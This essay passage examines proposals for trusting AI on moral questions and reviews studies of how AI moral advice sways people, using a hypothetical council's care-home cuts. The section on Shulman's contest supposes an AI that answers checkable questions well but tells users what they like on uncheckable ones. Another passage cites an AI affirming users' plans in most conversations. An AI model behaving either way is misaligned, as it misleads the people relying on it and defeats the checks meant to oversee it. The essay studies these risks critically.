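Bentham's Bulldog has two main doubts about the plan. The first is that equally good philosophers might reach different conclusions, so more skill might never make the ladders converge. The second is that, at some level, the ability to recognise good philosophy might no longer exceed the ability to do it. A reader who commented on Forethought's site wasn't convinced that recognition is ever the stronger ability. The essay answers the first doubt by comparing philosophy to biology, where anyone competent enough can see that the theory of evolution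 is true. But biologists had fossils, and later DNA, which could have contradicted the theory and didn't.

A ladder also passes on its mistakes. Suppose each generation has a 95 percent chance of grading by the same standard as the one before. The chance that the original standard survives is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, after ten generations and about 36 percent after twenty. Philosophers at the bottom might not notice the change, because by then the work would be too advanced for them to judge. They also couldn't rely on the systems at the top to report it, since a grader that judges by its own standard will usually approve of that standard.

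Zhu and Lazar's rewriting is a small example of what the second rung could look like. Two AI models found fault with nearly half of the criteria that human experts had written, and their changes raised every AI model's score. The two models may well have been right, and humans can still read and check each criterion, but they could not do that with a grader whose criteria they no longer understood.

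### What agreement is worth

Several of these proposals rely on agreement, between judges, between models or between ladders. Suppose that three judges answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70 percent of the time, and that before hearing them we think both answers equally likely. If the judges make their mistakes independently and all three agree, the probability that they are right is

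0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93 percent

If all three got their answer from the same book, they will agree even if the book is wrong, so their agreement leaves the probability at 70 percent.

Usually we don't know which of these situations we are in. The table shows how confident we should be in a unanimous answer if there is some chance that all the judges share one source, assuming they are independent if they don't.

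| Chance that the judges share one source | Three judges agree | Ten judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 87% | 76% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

In the third row, ten judges who agree deserve less confidence than three. Ten independent judges who are each right only 70 percent of the time would seldom be unanimous, so if they are, they probably share a source. With a 10 percent chance of a shared source to begin with, unanimity among ten raises it to about 80 percent. (We could also conclude that the judges are more reliable than we thought, but on moral questions there is no answer key that would let us measure their reliability.)

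Agreement can count against an answer. If three independent judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly only 40 percent of the time, their unanimous answer has a 23 percent chance of being right. Three slaveholders who agreed about slavery would have been in roughly this position, and their views would also have come from a shared source.

AI systems from different companies learn from many of the same books and websites, and companies adjust them using similar kinds of human feedback. So when they agree about a moral question, the agreement may well come from their shared training. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, the two AI judges agreed 89.6 percent of the time about whether a defence had failed, and the researchers settled the other cases by hand. But only about 18 percent of defences failed, and two judges who each marked 18 percent as failures at random would agree about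 70 percent of the time. The AI judges agreed much more often than that, but they could still make the same mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several different methods and trusting them where they converge. This would help most if the methods failed for different reasons. A system with a false view might win debates, meet the experts' criteria and impress the philosophers at the bottom of the ladder, all because it is persuasive. Passing all three tests would then be little better evidence for its view than passing one.

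### Shulman's contest

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, proposes a way to get philosophical answers from AI without people having to judge the philosophy themselves. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in the Forethought essay and considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that follow different rules of reasoning. Some might rely more on intuitions, care more about simplicity than about fitting every piece of data, or favor intuitions about particular cases over those about general principles. The systems would then compete on verifiable questions in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would put their philosophical questions to the winners and trust the answers.

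The idea is that good habits of thought carry over, so a person who is careful with evidence about the weather is probably more careful than most about punishment too. We also believe many things we can't check because they follow from theories we have tested. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have moved out of the visible universe, which we think still exist. A reader on Forethought's site points out that this confidence comes from physics well supported by observation, and thinks ethics works the same way. But the laws of physics apply to stars both inside and outside the visible universe, and nobody has shown that any tested theory applies to the sheriff's case in a similar way.

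A contest can only select rules that affect the answers to its questions. Suppose the systems differ in how strongly they prefer simple explanations of data, how quickly they change their minds, and whether they trust moral principles or moral judgments about cases. With two settings for each, there are eight systems. Testing them on forecasting and physics could show which settings of the first two are best. That would leave two winners, one that reasons like Nadia and one that reasons like Owen, and they would disagree about the sheriff. If one finished slightly ahead by luck, people might take the result as support for its moral views.

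Bentham's Bulldog raises much the same worry. Reasoning well about verifiable questions may mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, whereas reasoning well about morality may require starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training might also give a superintelligent system better intuitions. For example, people care too little about the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, partly because they can't picture either number, and a machine might not have that problem. If the winning systems still disagreed, people could combine their views to reduce the effect of any one system's quirks.

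In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues found almost no relationship between models' scores for moral reasoning and their results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, or users' preferences (the correlations ran from −0.25 to 0.22). This is weak evidence against Shulman's assumption that skill carries over, since the comparison covered a modest number of models and the moral scores depended heavily on response length and on how the experts worded their criteria.

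A system could also pass the contest and still reason differently when nobody can check the answer. If it can tell which questions are verifiable, as a capable system surely could, it might forecast very well because mistakes lose it points, but answer philosophical questions with whatever its users like to hear. The contest would not reveal this, because it includes only verifiable questions.

Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60 percent chance that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks such systems would likely at least get closer than humans do. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if systems with excellent methods in other fields can't do philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure us that any system had found the right answers. One reader replied that besides extrapolating from verifiable questions, we can ask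 whether a system's rules of reasoning seem plausible in their own right.

Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the plan should probably include some unverifiable questions whose answers we are confident about. Slavery is an obvious choice, but any system trained on modern books would pass, since nearly all modern authors condemn it. Developers could make the test harder by training systems only on texts written before 1700 and seeing which rules of reasoning led them to condemn slavery anyway. A system that passed would deserve some trust, but it would have passed by reaching a conclusion we already hold. People in 1700 could have used the same kind of test to choose systems that approved of slavery.

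## What changes when people rely on AI for moral and philosophical conclusions

People already ask AI systems moral questions and act on the answers, although nobody has a test for whether the answers are right. A moral error in one answer can affect many decisions at once, and the people who might have noticed it may be consulting the same system.

### From one answer to a policy

Suppose a city council has to cut spending on its care homes and asks an AI system which cuts would do the least harm. The answer is long, fair-minded and factually correct. But it assumes that distress matters much less if the person will soon forget it, as some doctors once argued about newborns, so the system recommends cutting evening staff on the dementia wards first. Suppose this assumption is wrong. The council follows the recommendation, and residents who used to have company in the evenings now spend them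 alone and frightened.

Inspectors count falls, infections and weight loss, and none of these has risen. If an inspector reported the fear, the council would learn nothing new, because the answer had predicted the fear and given it little weight. So the council, like the planter, gets no evidence that would prompt it to correct its judgment.

Argument might still expose the error. Suppose twenty officials and councillors would once have thought the cuts through for themselves, each with a 10 percent chance of questioning the assumption about memory. The chance that at least one would question it would have been 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If seventeen of them now find the system's answer sensible and look no further, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people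 who agree with an AI system's conclusion may examine its reasoning less.

A dementia charity that objects to the cuts uses the same system to prepare its case and gets a polished letter about falls and infections. When the charity asks whether it has missed anything, the reply relies on the same assumption about memory. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks using AI makes it easy to act as if one had some special intelligence, and much harder to become more intelligent. The charity's letters could improve without its staff getting any better at finding the flaw.

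Then a resident's daughter complains that her mother cries every evening. The system, which the council uses to sort complaints, files this one under temporary distress and notes that the home followed its policy. Nobody with influence reads the complaint. The mother can't add anything because she has forgotten by morning.

The public might accept this arrangement. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that its 302 participants were more willing to have AI check whether others were following moral rules than to have it make moral decisions (average preference scores of 47 and 34). Many said AI has no ulterior motives. But the daughter is objecting to the rule itself, and a system that checks compliance will correctly report that everyone obeyed it.

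Some automated advisers can't represent disagreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Modern language models learn from millions of people who disagree, but developers still influence which of those people an answer sounds like.

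Other councils might have provided a comparison. Suppose a hundred of them face the same cuts, and each has a 10 percent chance of making this mistake. If they decide separately, about ten will make it, and people can compare their evenings with those at the other ninety, which have enough staff. If they all follow one system, there is a 90 percent chance that none makes it and a 10 percent chance that all do. The expected number of mistaken councils is ten either way, but if all of them are wrong, none has enough evening staff to serve as a comparison.

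### Experiments on AI moral advice

How realistic this is depends partly on whether AI advice changes what people think is right. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people about the Push version of the trolley problem. Each participant first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers varied whether the advice favoured pushing, whether it included an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table gives the percentage who then said that pushing was right.

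| Attributed to | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78 | 19 |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 points, and removing the argument had no significant effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a dilemma welcome any way out. The study had no group without advice, so the results don't show how far each recommendation moved people's judgments. Judgments about trolley cases are also easy to change, as the experiments on reading order found.

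Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday problems instead. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle his laptop for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. In their first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish or the unselfish option. The two kinds of advice led to answers about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale, whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI system or to a philosopher.

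In the second study, 490 people first watched the system perform either well or absurdly. One participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, and the system recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. People rated the absurd version far worse, but when it later gave sensible-sounding moral advice, they moved towards that advice as much as people who had seen the system perform well. In the third study, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, though obviously bad reasons may have put them off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each answer that seems good enough. A less worrying possibility is that a bare recommendation reminds people of reasons they already know, such as why it matters to keep a promise to an uncle.

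These effects may last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people recruited through a university in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency where someone's rating was high and for strictness where it was low. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at follow-up. Among the 26 people who had low ratings to raise, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

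When people rate something twice, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle, and in this design that shift would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but their comparison conversations were about acts that people had already rated near the middle, so a larger study is needed to check. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, based on the fact that participants liked both chatbots equally and found them equally convincing. This is only indirect evidence.

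A study with real money at stake found no effect of AI advice on charitable donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants found the AI adviser much more trustworthy than the human one (by 0.92 standard deviations) and more convincing by a similar margin. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

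When asked directly how to split the money, the model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as for human advisers. So a test of a model's moral views in isolation may be a poor predictor of the advice people will get.

### How people compare AI advice with experts'

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had GPT-4 answer twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by Kwame Anthony Appiah, in his style. In a pilot with 187 people, readers who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's and Appiah's answers equally useful. When asked to choose, they preferred GPT-4's answer 57 percent of the time. The rate was 60 percent among members of the public, 51 percent among business students, and 55 percent among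 a small panel of academics and clergy, though only the public's preference was clearly greater than chance.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of people, without knowing the source of either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes research in which 501 Americans preferred an older GPT model's moral explanations to other people's.

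*People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, from the University of Kent, describes four studies with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, especially when the AI gave utilitarian advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found greater trust in humans, but participants still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice.

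People's stated distrust of AI advice may also fade with use. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, with 642 people, 73 percent of one group said they would rather have a human expert's advice than an AI's. Among people who read both answers, 53 percent chose the expert's as more useful when the sources were labelled, and 46 percent did when they weren't. The first group was asked whose advice they would want, not which answer was more useful, so reading the advice may not explain the whole drop. None of these ratings shows who was right about the dilemmas, because they have no verified answers.

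### Persuasion and accuracy

The systems in the laptop and donation studies gave advice, but someone who wants a particular conclusion can instead tell a system to argue for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well this works in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal out of 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

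| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them, and the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views.

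Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result for questions with right answers. In the condition where advisers weren't consistently helpful, participants rated AI advisers more persuasive than human ones (5.3 against 4.4 out of 7) but equally incorrect (4.0 for both). People who can't tell true claims about a budget from false ones are even less likely to notice a false moral premise.

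In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Maier and colleagues found no such effect, probably because they had not told their chatbot to raise money, and because giving away part of a possible £97 is a bigger decision. The danger to the council may therefore depend on whether anyone wants the cuts and instructs an AI to argue for them.

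### How AI could expose more errors

The same abilities could make moral errors easier to find. No official has time to read every past council decision, but an AI system could compare the new rule with thousands of the council's other policies in an afternoon. It might find that the local hospital gives pain relief to patients whose sedatives will make them forget the procedure. If the council thinks the hospital is right, it has a reason to doubt the claim that forgotten distress hardly matters.

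AI could also bring more attention to neglected victims. Irwin Schatz's letter about the Tuskegee study was filed away because one researcher chose not to answer it. An AI system that read every complaint and every published paper could keep bringing such cases to people outside the organisation. John Fryer had to wear a mask to protect his career when he spoke to his fellow psychiatrists, but an AI system could raise an objection repeatedly without that risk. Hackenburg and colleagues write that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities compete with richer opponents.

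A little evidence suggests that AI can get people to think more about a moral choice. Maier and colleagues' participants asked an AI adviser more factual and ethical questions than they asked a human one. But the AI affirmed what people planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. The AI never challenged people outright, and human advisers did so only 3 percent of the time. So whether AI helps may depend on what people ask for. The council would probably have done better to ask "Which of our other policies conflicts with this one?" than "Is this policy acceptable?"

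### Whether people could recover from a philosophical error

If the council later changes its mind, it can hire the evening staff again. Wei Dai worries about mistakes that leave people unable to change course. In one online discussion, a critic asked why bad philosophy that looks good is more dangerous than bad economic policies that look good. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. He fears that people will gain the power to make their values permanent, and that some will use it to prove their loyalty to a religion or ideology.

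The critic also expected people to notice that AI systems were bad at philosophy and not give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. But bad philosophy is harder to notice than bad mathematics, which people detect when a proof fails, and readers already rate AI moral advice about as highly as a leading philosopher's.

In an older exchange, a researcher working on how to keep AI systems under control told Dai that philosophical errors would probably do only modest harm over the next "subjective century". Subjective time measures how much thinking and development takes place, so if AI sped everything up a hundredfold, a subjective century would last one year. The researcher roughly guessed that gaps in the best available philosophy reduce the value of the future by 1 to 2 percent "per doubling". If that means each doubling of the world economy,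 five doublings would reduce it by about 5 to 10 percent (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 and 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

Much of the disagreement is about three things:

- Whether irreversible choices are coming soon. The researcher saw no serious candidates, and thought expansion into space was far off in subjective time. Dai answered that large nuclear arsenals had already created a serious risk, and may have rested partly on philosophical mistakes.
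- Whether AI will speed up philosophy as much as technology. Dai expects it to help first with activities people understand mathematically, such as proofs and chess, and with moral philosophy among the last. The researcher agreed that a gap between the two would add to the cost.
- Which errors count. The researcher left out the harm people do by ignoring the best philosophy available, which could easily be larger.

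The evidence so far favors Dai on the second point, since AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical results that people can check and nothing comparable in ethics. The first point is harder to judge, but even on the researcher's figures, losing 5 percent of the future would be an enormous loss in absolute terms, even if the share is "modest."

### Handing major decisions to AI

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks keeping humans in charge might be the irreversible mistake. In his 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, he argued that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks that making present human values permanent would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that drifting aimlessly would be barely better. The remaining option is to build AI systems that people can trust to do moral philosophy. Evan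 Williams's argument supports Adelstein's objection to permanence, because a society that is probably committing some moral catastrophe shouldn't want to preserve its values forever.

The handover could take several forms, such as voters electing AI representatives, or people gradually losing their influence without deciding to give it up. Adelstein also argues from democracy that if digital minds vastly outnumbered humans and deserved political rights, excluding them would disenfranchise most of the population. But whether they deserve those rights depends on whether they are moral patients, which nobody can yet check. If they aren't, giving them the vote would transfer power from humans to voters with no interests to protect.

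He leans towards telling AI systems to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, and expects both instructions to produce the same result. If he is wrong, the choice between them matters a great deal, and checking whether the systems had succeeded would be equally hard under either instruction. Moorhouse's doubt about AI systems evaluating their own reasoning seems the stronger consideration, because Adelstein needs trustworthy moral philosophers, and the substitute tests for them work best on questions where people already know the answer.

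The interview also covered the risk that developers will reject moral conclusions that seem weird and so settle permanently for something mediocre. But a developer who accepted every weird conclusion would have no protection against the wrong ones.

### Safeguards

The most natural protection is to keep decisions reversible. If people could cancel a handover, they could correct a bad system, though they might also cancel a good one because its conclusions shocked them. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed the alternative of binding ourselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he was tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. That makes sense only for someone with good reason to trust the course already set. But reversibility protects people only if somebody wants to reverse the decision. To deal with this, the council could make its rule expire after two years unless people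 who hadn't used the system made a fresh case for it, though some residents would have died by then.

Waiting a year before acting on a surprising moral argument should remove much of the effect of eloquence. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again, mostly about ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A shorter delay may not be enough, since the shifts that Teng and colleagues reported hadn't faded after two weeks. But waiting a year would also remove much of the effect of good arguments, and if the argument is right, victims would continue to be harmed during the delay.

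Stated uncertainty can change a decision even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the evening staff prevent 100 units of distress that residents would forget, and the same money spent elsewhere would prevent 25 units that people would remember. If forgotten distress has a tenth of the usual weight, the staff prevent the equivalent of only 10 units, and the council cuts them. If the system instead reports a 30 percent chance that forgotten distress has full weight, the expected weight is

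0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and the staff are worth 37 units, so they stay. Some philosophers doubt that we can average over moral views like this, and nobody can check whether 30 percent is a good estimate. But a system that reported no doubt at all would be claiming to know something that philosophers still dispute.

Developers could also train chatbots to decline moral questions, but Krügel and colleagues note that a chatbot may fail to recognise them, and the council's question looked like a budget question. In Chicago Booth Review's *Do We Trust A.I. to Make the Right Decisions?*, the researcher Berkeley Dietvorst advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say where a decision has a clear moral impact. Human review helps less if the reviewer reads the AI's recommendation first, since people move towards such advice even when they say they distrust it. Officials could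 write down their own view beforehand, which would at least show whether the system had changed it.

Protecting dissent is the most direct way to address the loss of independent thinkers. If the council asked five more of its twenty people to work without the system, eight would be thinking independently, and the chance that someone questioned the assumption would rise from 27 to 57 percent. The council could also pay people to read a random sample of the complaints the system had dismissed. Dissenters also need somewhere to take their objections. Peter Buxtun's objections to the Tuskegee study had no effect until he went to a reporter who didn't answer to his superiors. A reporter might be less help to a dissenter on the council if they relied on the council's AI system to judge whether the story was worth running.
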